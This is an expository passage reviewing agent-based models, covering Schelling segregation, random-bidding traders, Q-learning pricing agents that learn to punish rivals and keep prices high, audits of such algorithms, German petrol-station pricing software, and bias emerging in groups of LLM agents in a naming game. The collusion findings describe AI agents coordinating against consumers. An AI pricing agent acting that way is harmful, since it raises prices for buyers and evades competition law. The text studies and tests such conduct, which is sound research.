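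Suppose one neighbourhood happens to be 55% group A and another 55% group B. A member of B in the first neighbourhood has a score of 0.90 and could get 0.925 in the second. A member of A in the first has 0.925 and would drop to 0.90 by moving. Only the local minorities gain from moving, and each of their moves makes both neighbourhoods less evenly mixed. The same comparison holds at 75% and at 90%, so the process can continue until everyone has a score of 0.25, even though all of them could have had 1.

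The slight preference for being in the majority causes this segregation. When van de Rijt and colleagues reduced the 0.25 towards zero, the segregation collapsed. It also disappeared when they replaced the peaked function with a threshold version, in which any share of like neighbours between one quarter and three quarters scored 1, so an agent with 55% like neighbours had no reason to move.

Some models drop even the preference for similar neighbors. Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg (2012), in *Segregation That No One Seeks*, modeled agents that preferred to be in the minority and still found segregation when the agents cared about the wider community around them. They conclude that many different motives can produce segregation.

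### The dispute over gradual preferences

An agent with a threshold of one half is satisfied when 51% of its neighbours are like itself, no more satisfied at 100%, and dissatisfied at 49%. The sociologists Bruch and Mare argued in *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (2006) that Schelling's result depended on this sharp cutoff. Survey answers from Detroit and other American cities suggested that people respond gradually to the composition of a neighbourhood. When Bruch and Mare gave simulated agents gradual preferences, high segregation did not appear.

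Their agents choose among the available places with some randomness. The probability of choosing place j is

pⱼ = exp(βF(xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(βF(xₖ)),

where xⱼ is the share of like neighbours at j and the sum runs over all the places on offer. For threshold preferences, F is 1 if x is at least one half and 0 otherwise. For gradual preferences, F is simply x. The number β sets how much composition counts relative to chance. At β = 0 the choice is completely random, and with a very large β the agent always takes the best place.

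Bruch and Mare reported that gradual preferences prevented segregation at every β they tried, from 1 to 55. Van de Rijt and colleagues rebuilt the simulation twice, in two programming languages, and found this only at β = 1, where choices are very noisy. At that setting, an agent with a threshold that is offered equal numbers of good and bad places picks a bad one 27% of the time. At β = 55, gradual preferences produced more segregation after a million steps than thresholds did. Raising β from 1 to 55 increased the dissimilarity index by 0.53 with gradual preferences and by 0.25 with thresholds, while switching between the two kinds of preference changed it by at most 0.17.

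A model with just two neighbourhoods shows where the change occurs. Let m be the share of group A that lives in neighbourhood 1, and let group B be its mirror image. With gradual preferences, the share in the next round is

m′ = exp(βm) / [exp(βm) + exp(β(1 − m))].

An even split (m = 0.50) always stays even. Near that point, each round multiplies any small deviation by β/2, so deviations die out if β is below 2 and grow if it is above 2. The next table starts from complete segregation.

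| Round | Share of A in neighbourhood 1, β = 1 | Share of A in neighbourhood 1, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 2 | 61% | 94% |
| 3 | 56% | 93% |
| 4 | 53% | 93% |

At β = 1, a few agents move by mistake, which makes the other neighbourhood slightly more attractive to their group, so more follow. Bruch and Mare correctly identified this cascade towards integration, and van de Rijt and colleagues call it an important discovery. At β = 3, agents make the same mistakes, but too few others follow and the neighbourhoods remain segregated.

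In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) admitted an error in their code. They withdrew the claim that realistic preferences do not lead to high segregation, since the corrected program produced high segregation from the Detroit answers. They still held that the shape of preferences matters. Below a β of about 5, thresholds still produced more segregation than gradual preferences. Above it, both produced high segregation, but gradual preferences did so sooner. Van de Rijt and colleagues had found more segregation with gradual preferences because they stopped after a million steps. In longer runs, the threshold agents caught up.

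Bruch and Mare also objected to the peaked function described above because it makes only an exact half-and-half mix fully satisfactory, which a single newcomer can spoil. In Detroit, by contrast, at least 85% of Black respondents were willing to live in neighbourhoods anywhere between 29% and 86% white. When Bruch and Mare gave both groups the Black respondents' preferences, the dissimilarity index ended at about 0.1, but segregation was very high when both groups had the white respondents' preferences.

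The corrected results preserve Schelling's main finding but add a condition. Agents who prefer mixture may segregate unless they are relatively indifferent across a broad range of mixtures, in which case they will integrate. The interpretation of β also needs more care than it usually gets. Bruch and Mare interpret the random part as everything about a place that the analyst has not measured, such as clean air or a nearby beach. Van de Rijt and colleagues had already rejected this interpretation because somebody who moved to be near a job or a good school would stay there, whereas these agents draw a new random number at every step and soon leave again.

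### Dense networks and open cities

When an agent moves on a board, all its neighbours change at once. *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* (Anastasi and Dalla Riva, 2025) studies a social network in which agents change one link at a time. The 1,000 agents are split into two equal groups, and each starts with 80 random links. An agent whose share of contacts from its own group is below its threshold cuts a link to someone in the other group, and an agent with fewer than 40 links adds one at random.

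| Threshold | Final share of like contacts |
|---|---|
| 45% or less | 50% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 60% | 62% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% |

The agents end up barely more segregated than their thresholds require. A threshold of one half gives 52% like neighbours here, compared with about 80% on Schelling's board. Anastasi and Dalla Riva attribute this to density, since each of an agent's 80 links is only 1.25% of its contacts and the agent can therefore stop as soon as it reaches its threshold. Schelling had already noticed that larger neighbourhoods weaken segregation, at least for moderate demands. But a discontented agent in the network can also cut one link at a time, whereas on the board it has to move, which changes all its neighbours at once. Cutting single links would limit overshooting even in a fairly sparse network. Separating the two explanations would require a run with 80 contacts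 in which a discontented agent has to replace all of them together.

van Dissel, Pham and Merbis (2026), in *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes*, kept a preference for one's own type but did away with thresholds and with any attempt by agents to improve their situation. Each square on their board is empty or holds an agent of type A or B, and agents arrive and leave at random. Neighbours only alter the rates. An in-group rate governs how strongly agents attract their own type and drive out the other, and an out-group rate does the reverse. Both types have identical rates. When the in-group rate exceeds the out-group rate, like agents cluster, as in Schelling's model.

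At a higher in-group rate something new happens. One type takes over most of the city, and chance decides which. Schelling's board cannot produce this outcome because the number of agents in each group is fixed there, whereas agents of the open city come and go. An approximation that ignores who is next to whom puts the critical in-group rate at

¼ + 3s + T/8,

where s is the out-group rate and T is the rate of spontaneous departure divided by the rate of arrival. With s = 0.5 and T = 1, that comes to about 1.9. In the full simulation the change occurred at about 3.8, so the spatial arrangement roughly doubled the rate at which one type takes over. For anyone studying a platform that agents can join and leave, the practical lesson is that one type's dominance is not evidence that its members are more hostile or more capable.

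### Traders who bid at random

Economists have an equivalent baseline for markets. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, a market where buyers and sellers both call out prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. In one version the programs could name any price. In the other, a budget constraint stopped buyers from bidding more than the good was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. With the constraint, the market achieved close to 100% of the largest possible gains from trade, a share called its efficiency, which was about as high as with human traders.

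A small market shows why forbidding traders to trade at a loss can raise efficiency so much. Two buyers value a good at 100 and 60, and two sellers can supply it at a cost of 40 and 80. The best outcome is a single trade between the buyer at 100 and the seller at 40, with a gain of 60. Without the constraint, all four eventually trade, some at a loss, and the total gain is 160 − 120 = 40, or 67% of the maximum. With the constraint, the buyer at 60 can never trade with the seller at 80. Suppose random pairs meet, buyers bid at random between zero and their value, and sellers ask at random between their cost and 200. The best trade then happens first 75% of the time. Otherwise, the buyer at 100 trades with the seller at 80 and the buyer at 60 trades with the seller at 40, for a total gain of 40. The average gain is 55, or 92% of the maximum, even though no trader is trying to make the market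 efficient.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero Is Not Enough*, showed that this structure does not reliably produce competitive prices. Random traders trade near the competitive price on average when the supply and demand curves are roughly mirror images. When the curves have other shapes, the average price can be far from the competitive one, and Cliff and Bruten could predict the gap from the probability distributions of the bids and offers. To bring prices to the competitive level, they needed traders that used a simple learning rule to adjust their profit margins in response to the market.

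The failure can be mistaken for collusion. Suppose every buyer values a good at 100, every seller can supply it at 50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition would push the price down to 50, and a cartel would charge 100. Suppose also that random traders with a budget constraint meet in pairs and split the difference whenever the bid is at least as high as the offer. Prices then fall between 50 and 100 and average 75. If every buyer eventually trades, the market is perfectly efficient, but its profit-gain index is 0.50.

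A similar problem arises in the logit duopoly from the previous section. If both sellers keep the price at 1.70, their index is 0.71. If each instead tosses a coin in every round to choose between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925, the average price is still 1.70. But one seller undercuts the other by accident half the time, so their average profit is 0.262, which gives an index of 0.34. These sellers cannot collude, since they don't react to anything. Their index is positive because the list of permitted prices contains nothing below the competitive level. An experimenter who lets LLM agents choose from a list should therefore first run coin-tossing sellers on the same list and use their index, rather than 0, as the baseline.

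### Sufficient causes and actual causes

A successful baseline shows that the rules are enough to produce an outcome when agents have some minimal disposition, and even very simple agents have one. Schelling's agents have a threshold, without which nobody on the board would move. Gode and Sunder's traders have a budget constraint that stops them from trading at a loss, and the auction would waste much of its potential gain if it were removed.

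A baseline that fails to reproduce the result is informative too. Random traders cannot punish anyone for undercutting, so a cartel that depends on punishment can't form among them. If LLM sellers in the same market do punish, that ability has to come from the agents. Still, subtracting the random traders' index from the LLM sellers' index, say 0.34 from 0.90, doesn't show that strategy accounts for the remaining 0.56, because the LLM sellers may have reached their prices by a process that has nothing in common with random trading.

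For the same reason, Schelling's model cannot show how any real city became segregated. It leaves out organised discrimination and the separation of rich and poor, and Schelling accepted that individual choice might matter less than either. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online research notebook, calls the model beautiful but says it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

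Census data offer some support for part of the mechanism. In *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, Card, Mas and Rothstein examined American neighbourhoods from 1970 to 2000 and found that in most cities the white population began to fall sharply once the minority share passed a point between 5% and 20%. The model with a fixed boundary predicts this kind of sudden departure. The finding does little to explain how all-white neighbourhoods arose, and a departure at 5% implies far less tolerance than Schelling's agents had.

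Researchers who study software agents have an advantage, because they can usually log every move. If the agents separate in the way Schelling's model describes, those that leave should be the ones with few like neighbours at the time, and a population that starts in a chequered pattern should stay in it. If agents with many like neighbours leave just as often, or the chequered pattern breaks up anyway, something else is separating the groups.

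## Checking whether high prices come from strategy or from the way agents learn

Sellers that learn by trial and error start by pricing at random and end with a fixed strategy. If their final prices are high, they may have learned that undercutting brings retaliation, or they may have stopped learning before they found out that undercutting pays. To tell which happened, an investigator has to examine both how the sellers react to each other and how they learned.

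### How a Q-learning seller sets its price

In the simulations of Calvano and colleagues, a seller's situation is the pair of prices that it and its rival charged in the last round. With 15 permitted prices, there are 225 situations and 15 choices in each, so the seller keeps a table of 3,375 estimates. Each one estimates the seller's total profit if it charges a given price in a given situation and the price with the highest estimate in every later round, with later profits discounted by δ.

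After every round the seller corrects one number in the table, the estimate for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95.

Suppose both sellers have been charging 1.70. One of them estimates that staying there is worth 6.08 and that cutting to 1.58 is worth 6.10, so it cuts, and earns 0.321. Its best estimate for the new situation is only 5.85, because in the past its profits fell after a cut like this. The new estimate for cutting is

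0.85 × 6.10 + 0.15 × (0.321 + 0.95 × 5.85) = 6.07.

This is less than 6.08, so next time the seller will stay at 1.70. It has learned only that the situation after a cut is worth less, and has no notion of a rival or of retaliation.

A seller that always chose the price with the highest estimate would learn very little about the other prices. So in round t, each seller picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt), which is called exploration. In the main experiment β is 0.000004, so this probability is 67% after 100,000 rounds, 10% after about 576,000 and 2% after a million. Over a whole session, a seller tries each price in each situation about 20 times through random choices alone.

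### Training and results

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. The sellers knew nothing about demand and could not communicate. A session ended when neither seller's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive rounds. Nearly all sessions reached this point, taking from 400,000 to several million rounds. At one mid-range setting the average was 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years if sellers repriced every five minutes.

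The profit-gain index in the main experiment was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. The sellers coordinated in many ways. When there were two, they started out identical but settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the other sessions they charged different prices, repeated a cycle of prices, or both.

The decline from two sellers to four is only partly an effect of interaction structure. A third seller enlarges each table from 3,375 estimates to about 50,000, and a fourth to over 750,000, while the amount of exploration stays the same. When Calvano and colleagues gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the index rose from 64% to about 75%. So about half of the 21-point drop seen when the third seller was added happened because the sellers had not had enough practice.

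### The forced-deviation test

To find out why neither seller undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues waited until the strategies had settled before forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. Both sellers then went back to following their learned strategies.

In the sessions where both sellers had settled on 1.70, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 10%, to roughly 1.53. It did so whether the forced cut was to 1.43 or only to 1.66. The seller that had made the forced cut also charged a low price in that round, although it was free to return to 1.70. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds.

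According to the demand formula, the seller that cut its price to 1.58 earns 0.321 instead of 0.304, a gain of 0.017. In the next round, with both prices near 1.54, it earns about 0.244, which is 0.060 less than before the cut. The first round of retaliation alone therefore costs the seller more than three times what it gained. Over the whole episode, the cut reduced discounted profit by about 3%. Across all sessions, cutting the price was unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

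### Why the fall and the recovery both matter

A competitive seller would also lower its price after a rival does, so a price cut in response to a rival's cut doesn't prove punishment. The next table compares how three kinds of seller respond when a rival cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.58. The first two rows follow from the demand formula.

| Kind of seller | Its next price | Later prices |
|---|---|---|
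| Believes that buyers are less sensitive to price than they are (m = 0.42 instead of 0.25) | 1.67 | Back to 1.70 |
| Always makes the most profitable reply to the rival's last price | 1.52 | Down to the competitive 1.473 |
| Q-learning seller in Calvano and colleagues' test | About 1.53 | Back to about 1.70 |

The seller that misjudges demand returns to the high price but hardly reacts to the cut, so undercutting it is profitable. The seller that always makes the best immediate reply reacts sharply but never returns to the high price, and it would not have been charging 1.70 in the first place. Only a seller that reacts sharply to a cut and then goes back to the high price both deters undercutting and keeps prices high.

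The size of the reaction is also evidence of strategy. After a forced cut to 1.66, both sellers lowered their prices to about 1.54 before recovering. If prices had only been drifting back to their resting point, they would have risen from 1.66. Calvano and colleagues also varied the learning rate and the amount of exploration. Settings that produced harsher punishment tended to produce higher profits, with a correlation of 0.76.

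The sellers never learned the permanent punishment that the textbook calculation of collusion assumes. With so much random pricing during training, one seller would soon have undercut the other by accident, and permanent punishment would then have kept both at low prices. The sellers also didn't fully meet the textbook's second condition, that punishing must be in the punisher's own interest. Their strategies were very rarely the best possible in all 225 situations, although the average loss was under 2%.

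In these simulations both sellers choose at the same moment. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, studied Q-learning sellers that move in turn, and they too sustained prices above the competitive level. Each price stands for two rounds, and a seller reacts only to its rival's current price. Calvano and colleagues doubt that committing to a price for two rounds is realistic, since software can reprice very quickly, and they point out that the commitment may itself help sellers coordinate. A seller that raises its price cannot withdraw the increase in the next round, which makes it safer for the rival to follow. Taking turns also makes learning easier, because with 15 prices the table shrinks from 3,375 estimates to 225.

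### How sellers without memory can reach high prices

An older experiment suggests that high prices among Q-learning sellers don't always mean collusion. Calvano and colleagues report that Waltman and Kaymak (2008) studied Q-learning sellers that chose quantities, and found that they produced less than the competitive level, which kept prices high. Sellers with no memory and no concern for the future restricted output even more than the others, although without memory they could not have punished rivals.

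To see how this can happen, suppose two sellers in the logit duopoly can charge only the competitive price or the monopoly price. Each seller's profit in one round is then as follows.

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Seller charges 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

The low price earns more whatever the rival does. Suppose that neither seller remembers past prices or cares about the future, and that each keeps a running estimate of what each price earns, with a learning rate of 0.15. Both estimate 0.26 for the low price and 0.24 for the high one, so both charge the low price and earn 0.223. Their estimates for the low price fall towards 0.223 and drop below 0.24 after five rounds, while their estimates for the high price stay at 0.24 because neither has tried it. Both sellers then switch to the high price in the same round, earn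 0.337 each, and have no reason to switch back.

The sellers switch together only because they have had the same experiences. If one had switched alone, it would have earned 0.118 and returned to the low price at once. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and spontaneous collusion*, call this kind of link between the sellers' estimates "spontaneous coupling".

The example depends on what the sellers learn about prices they did not charge, which is the subject of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes's *The impact of artificial intelligence design on pricing* (2024). If each seller also learned after every round what the price it did not charge would have earned, then while both charged the low price, they would see that the high price would have earned only 0.118. Their estimate of the high price's earnings would fall faster than their estimate for the low price, so both would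 stay at the low, competitive price, even though the market and their goal are the same as before.

Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial intelligence: Can seemingly collusive outcomes be avoided?*, consider too little exploration as another cause of high prices. In the example, once both sellers charge the high price, the estimate for the low price is about 0.239. A seller that tries the low price earns 0.368, but its estimate moves only 15% of the way toward that figure. If the rival keeps its price high, the seller needs nine tries before the low price looks better than the high one. If exploration ends after six, both sellers keep charging the high price and look like a cartel, although each could earn more by undercutting the other.

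In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) caution that Q-learning sellers may take too long to train for a real market, and that a cleverer competitor may be able to exploit the strategies they learn.

### What the defenders can answer

Calvano and colleagues ran two checks on whether their result was a learning error. When the sellers had no memory, the index was only slightly above what the gaps in the price list would produce. When the sellers gave less weight to future profits, the index fell steadily, to 16% at a δ of 0.35. Together with the forced-deviation test, these results are strong evidence that the sellers in the main experiment were punishing undercutters.

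The second check also found a small artefact of the kind the critics describe. When δ fell below 0.35, the index rose again, although collusion should become even harder as sellers grow less patient. Calvano and colleagues attribute the rise to the update formula, in which a lower δ also gives new information more weight and so disturbs learning. A positive index among impatient sellers is therefore not reliable evidence of collusion.

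To test for exploitation, they calculated how much a seller could gain by switching to the best possible reply to its rival's strategy. In about half the sessions of the main experiment, neither seller could gain anything, and the average gain was 0.2%. Even the cleverest competitor would therefore have little to exploit after training. It remains unclear whether it could exploit a seller that is still learning.

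The answer on training time is weaker. Profits started to rise long before the strategies settled, and firms can train their software in a simulation before they use it. But a strategy learned against one rival works badly against another. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with rivals they hadn't trained against, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time, though not quite to its old level. At one price change every five minutes, a tenth of the original 850,000 rounds would take more than nine months.

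Both sides can be right because they describe different sellers. Learning errors can produce high prices among sellers without memory, while punishment can sustain them among patient sellers that see past prices and explore a lot. Since either mechanism could be behind high prices in a given market, every new algorithm needs its own forced-deviation test to find out which one is at work.

### The learning rule as a disposition

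An agent keeps its learning rule when it moves to a new setting, so the rule is a disposition by the test for telling dispositions from structure. The rule includes the learning rate, the amount of exploration, the starting estimates, and any memory the owner builds in. The next table lists some of the variations Calvano and colleagues tried, each changing one part of the main experiment.

| Part changed | Variation | Profit-gain index |
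|---|---|---|
| None | Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Market | Four sellers | 56% |
| Market | One seller has a unit cost of 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| Market | Demand varies strongly at random | 70% |
| Market | One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Seller | Very high starting estimates and no random prices | Almost 100% |
| Seller | δ of 0.35 | 16% |
| Seller | No memory | Slightly above the effect of the price list |

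Changing the sellers moved the index much further than changing the market did. This result depends on which variations someone tries, so it is not general. The row for δ could also count as a change to the market, since δ depends partly on how often sellers can reprice.

The length of training may matter too. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) used the same algorithm, learning rate, exploration and δ as Calvano and colleagues, but stopped every run after a million rounds. Its mean index was 0.65, compared with their 0.85. The shorter training could explain part of the difference, although the price list was also slightly different.

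A learned strategy is harder to classify than the rule that produced it. When tested, it is a disposition, since it fixes what the seller would do in every situation. But the seller learned it by interacting with one particular rival, and most of the collusion disappears when the seller is paired with a stranger. In Eschenbaum and Meylahn's version of the rematching experiment, the mean index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. An inspector who tested one trained seller against an unfamiliar partner could therefore conclude that it competes, even if it had colluded in its own market for years.

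### Reading collusion from the graph of strategies

Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose a way to inspect a pair of trained sellers together, without information about demand. An authority freezes both pricing programs and records the price each would set in every possible situation. It then draws each situation as a point, with an arrow to the situation that follows. Every point has exactly one outgoing arrow, so each path ends in a resting point or a repeating cycle.

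With three permitted prices (low, middle and high), there are nine situations. If both sellers always charge the low price, all nine arrows lead directly to "both low". If the sellers instead maintain the high price by punishment, they stay at "both high", return to it from "both low", and go to "both low" from the other seven situations. Only two arrows then lead directly to the resting point, "both high", and eight of the nine situations reach it through "both low", counting "both low" itself.

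These two numbers are the main measures. Eschenbaum and Meylahn call the first the attractor in-degree and the second the maximum betweenness. They calculated both for the 101 equilibria of the three-price game.

| Outcome | Number of equilibria | Mean arrows into the resting point | Mean size of the bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 28 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Partly collusive | 48 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
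| Fully collusive | 25 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learning sellers, which chose among 15 prices, at values of δ from 0.1 to 0.95. The profit-gain index correlated at 0.67 with the bottleneck measure and at −0.67 with the number of arrows into the resting point. In the most collusive pairs at a δ of 0.95, one situation typically lay on the return paths of nearly all the others. Both correlations kept their signs with a different learning algorithm and among the rematched pairs.

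A correlation of 0.67 means that the measure accounts for about 45% of the variation in the index, which is too little to conclude that a particular pair is colluding. Eschenbaum and Meylahn present the method as a screen and offer no cut-off that holds across markets. The method also misses collusion sustained by permanent punishment, because the collusive price then forms a small separate part of the graph. Of the 28 equilibria classed as competitive in the table, 27 contain such a part. This matters less for Q-learning sellers, since they rarely learn to punish permanently.

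The choice of benchmark is a bigger problem for the dispute about learning errors. Eschenbaum and Meylahn validated their measures against the profit-gain index, which is just as high when sellers' profits come from learning errors. Comparing the measures with the forced-deviation test would show more directly whether the bottleneck indicates punishment.

The graph could still help if the authority also knows the prices. The sellers without memory in the earlier example charge the high price in every situation, so all their arrows lead straight to "both high". Apart from its labels, this graph is the same as the one for perfect competition. When prices are high, a graph like this would suggest a learning error, while a graph with a bottleneck would suggest punishment.

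The number of questions grows quickly with more sellers and longer memories. With 15 possible prices, two sellers that remember one round can face 225 situations, while three sellers that remember two rounds can face more than 11 million. The authority must also check that the frozen program is the one the firm uses. In its present form, the method doesn't work for programs that keep learning or that sometimes set different prices in the same situation, as LLM sellers can.

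### German petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, investigators can usually see prices but not the programs that set them. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, whose prices are public. No record shows which stations adopted the pricing software that became widely available in 2017, or when. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the paper's co-authors, explain the method in a summary with the same title.

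They looked for a sudden change in four aspects of each station's behaviour:

- how often it changed its price in a day
- how fast it reacted to competitors' prices
- how it responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

For each station, the researchers found the week with the strongest evidence of a break in each of four aspects. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this condition, mostly in the summer of 2017.

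The timing of the breaks is better evidence than the 20%. If a station's four strongest breaks fell at random over three years, two of them would lie within four weeks of each other about 27% of the time. Requiring each break to be statistically significant would lower that probability, but some of the supposed adopters are probably stations whose breaks coincided by chance. But chance would not concentrate the breaks in the months when the software came onto the market.

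Stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their margins. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters may support or subsidise adoption. With this correction, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%, according to Clark and Ershov. The 9% and 28% that Hammond and colleagues cite come from an earlier version of the study.

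Assad and colleagues found no rise in margins at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station adopted, while MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its announcement of a talk by Ershov.

This is close to a two-by-two comparison in the field. If the software raised margins only by forecasting demand better or charging more at busy times, it should have raised them at stations without competitors too. Margins rose only where adopters faced other adopters, so the effect depends on the combination of software and market.

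Clark and Ershov also report something like a natural forced-deviation test. Where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, but no more likely to follow an increase. The method explains part of this finding, since a faster reaction to competitors is one of the four signs used to classify a station as an adopter, but it doesn't explain the difference between cuts and increases. A quick cut alone doesn't show collusion, because competitive sellers also respond to cuts. The collusive pattern also includes a later return to higher prices, and the summary does not report whether that happened.

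Timing could provide another check. Better forecasting should raise margins as soon as a station installs the software, whereas learning to coordinate should take time. The delay may be shorter than in the simulations, because commercial programs train on historical data first.

Researchers who infer that a station has adopted pricing software cannot tell which program it uses. Harrington (2024) writes that many German stations adopted software from one supplier, a2i Systems. If local competitors bought the same program, its design or shared data could have coordinated their prices without any learning between independent sellers. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anti-competitive behaviour by any of the companies, but they recommend that authorities take a census of the software in use. An authority that obtained the programs could then test each one against a copy of itself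 and against a competing product, forcing price cuts in both tests.

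## Comparing agents alone with groups of different sizes

An authority that has obtained a pricing program can run it alone, then run copies together in groups of increasing size. If a group of copies does only what each copy does alone, interaction isn't needed to explain its behaviour. The most thorough comparisons of this kind use LLM agents that choose words instead of prices. No word is worth more than another, so costs and demand can't explain why a group settles on a particular one. Collective bias is a group's tendency to settle on one of several equally good options, whatever its members prefer alone.

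### Measuring a preference before any interaction

An LLM computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and the program then draws one at random, favouring high scores. If only two words are allowed and their scores are w₁ and w₂, the probability of the first is

exp(w₁/T) / [exp(w₁/T) + exp(w₂/T)].

Raising the temperature setting, T, makes the choice more random. If two words have scores of 2.1 and 2.0, the first has a probability of 55% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 0.1, so a measured preference holds only for the temperature used to measure it.

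To find an agent's preference before any interaction, the experimenter sends the usual prompt with an empty record of past events and reads the probability of each of the two words. The prompt should list the words in random order, because some models favour whichever comes first. If the provider doesn't reveal the probabilities, the experimenter can repeat the prompt and count the answers, but this is less precise. Even with 10,000 answers, the measured share can easily be off by a percentage point, so a slight preference may go unnoticed.

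### The naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) used a five-step version of the naming game, a standard model of how groups arrive at shared conventions.

1. Pick two agents at random from the group.
2. Give each a prompt with the rules, the permitted words in random order, and a record of its own latest interactions, usually the last five.
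3. Let both choose a word at the same time.
4. Give both agents 100 points if the words match, and take 50 points from both if they don't.
5. Add the result to both records, drop the oldest entry from any record that is full, and pick a new pair.

The prompt describes a game with one partner and never mentions a group, and agents earn nothing for group-wide agreement. Even so, with all four models tested, groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters came to agree on a single letter. When the whole alphabet was available, groups agreed on A. This was expected because individual agents already chose A far more often than any other letter.

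The more interesting case has only two letters, Q and M, and the agents show no clear preference between them at first. Ashery and colleagues ran 40 groups with each model. They also tested how firmly an established convention holds by starting with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter and introducing committed agents, which always choose the other letter. The last two columns show the share of committed agents needed to overturn the convention.

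| Model | Chooses M when alone | Groups that settled on M | Share needed to overturn M | Share needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 13% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 42% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 67% | 46% |

The three Llama models show a clear collective bias. Claude's bias is doubtful, because 40 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as its 26 to 14 about 8% of the time. Committed agents could also overturn either letter equally easily in Claude's groups, which adds to the doubt.

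With Llama 3.1, a group that had agreed on Q moved to M without any committed agents. With Llama 2, overturning M required a committed majority of 67% of the group. Ashery and colleagues cite human experiments in which the tipping point was about 25%, but no single figure would fit these agents. The rows are also not fully comparable, because the Llama 3 test used groups of 48, a memory of three interactions and only three runs.

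### How neutral agents produce a biased group

At first, a Llama 3.1 agent treats the two letters nearly alike. It almost always repeats its letter after a match and almost always switches to its partner's after a mismatch. The bias appears as the agents' memories fill up.

By the third interaction, agents have come to favour the letter M. Averaged over the eight most likely memories at this stage, the probability of choosing it is 56%. For example, an agent that has had two mismatches and chose a different letter each time switches to M 85% of the time if it last chose Q and its partner chose M. If it last chose M and its partner chose Q, it switches to Q only 45% of the time. Agents then meet M more often in successful interactions, which makes them choose it still more.

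Ashery and colleagues also replaced the letters with random six-character strings, and the groups still favoured one string over the other. Barrie and Törnberg object that the agents may know the game from their training data. A model could recognise the game whatever the words are, which might help explain why groups agree, but not why they agree on one meaningless string more often than on another.

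### From two agents to a million

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extended the comparison to groups of almost any size. Querying a model for every choice would be too slow in a large population, so they queried it once for each possible memory. An interaction between two agents choosing from two words has four possible outcomes, so there are 1,365 possible memories of up to five interactions, including the empty one. They stored the probability of each word after each memory, and the simulated agents chose words according to these probabilities. The groups ranged from two agents to a million, according to the university's announcement by Quadir.

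The method works only if the stored probabilities match what live agents do. In the preprint of the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for four memories, and chance alone would produce about three such differences. The researchers also compared live and simulated groups in three cases and found nearly the same results.

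The study covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words, many with social meaning, such as {man, woman}. All agents in a group ran on the same model. In groups of 24, Flint and colleagues found three ways the group's choice differs from its members' first choice.

In amplification, the group strengthens a preference its members already have. Llama and GPT-4o agents choosing between "American" and "Mexican" leaned towards "Mexican" when alone, and groups settled on it even more often. In induction, a group of neutral agents becomes biased, as when groups came to favour "African" over "White". In reversal, the group tends to settle on the word its members initially disfavour. Agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" when alone, but most groups settled on "gay".

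Which option a group converges on can depend on the model. With the pair {her, his}, groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his". Individual agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences and followed the same rules, so the difference must come from how the models respond to their memories.

The minimal naming game, a simpler version of the game, supports this. Its agents keep a list of words they have heard, and an agent that knows both words picks one with a fixed probability. These agents also meet in random pairs and reach agreement, but they produce only amplification. Flint and colleagues know of no standard model of this type that produces induction or reversal. Random pairing and a tendency to agree are therefore not enough to produce either effect.

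### Why larger groups are more predictable

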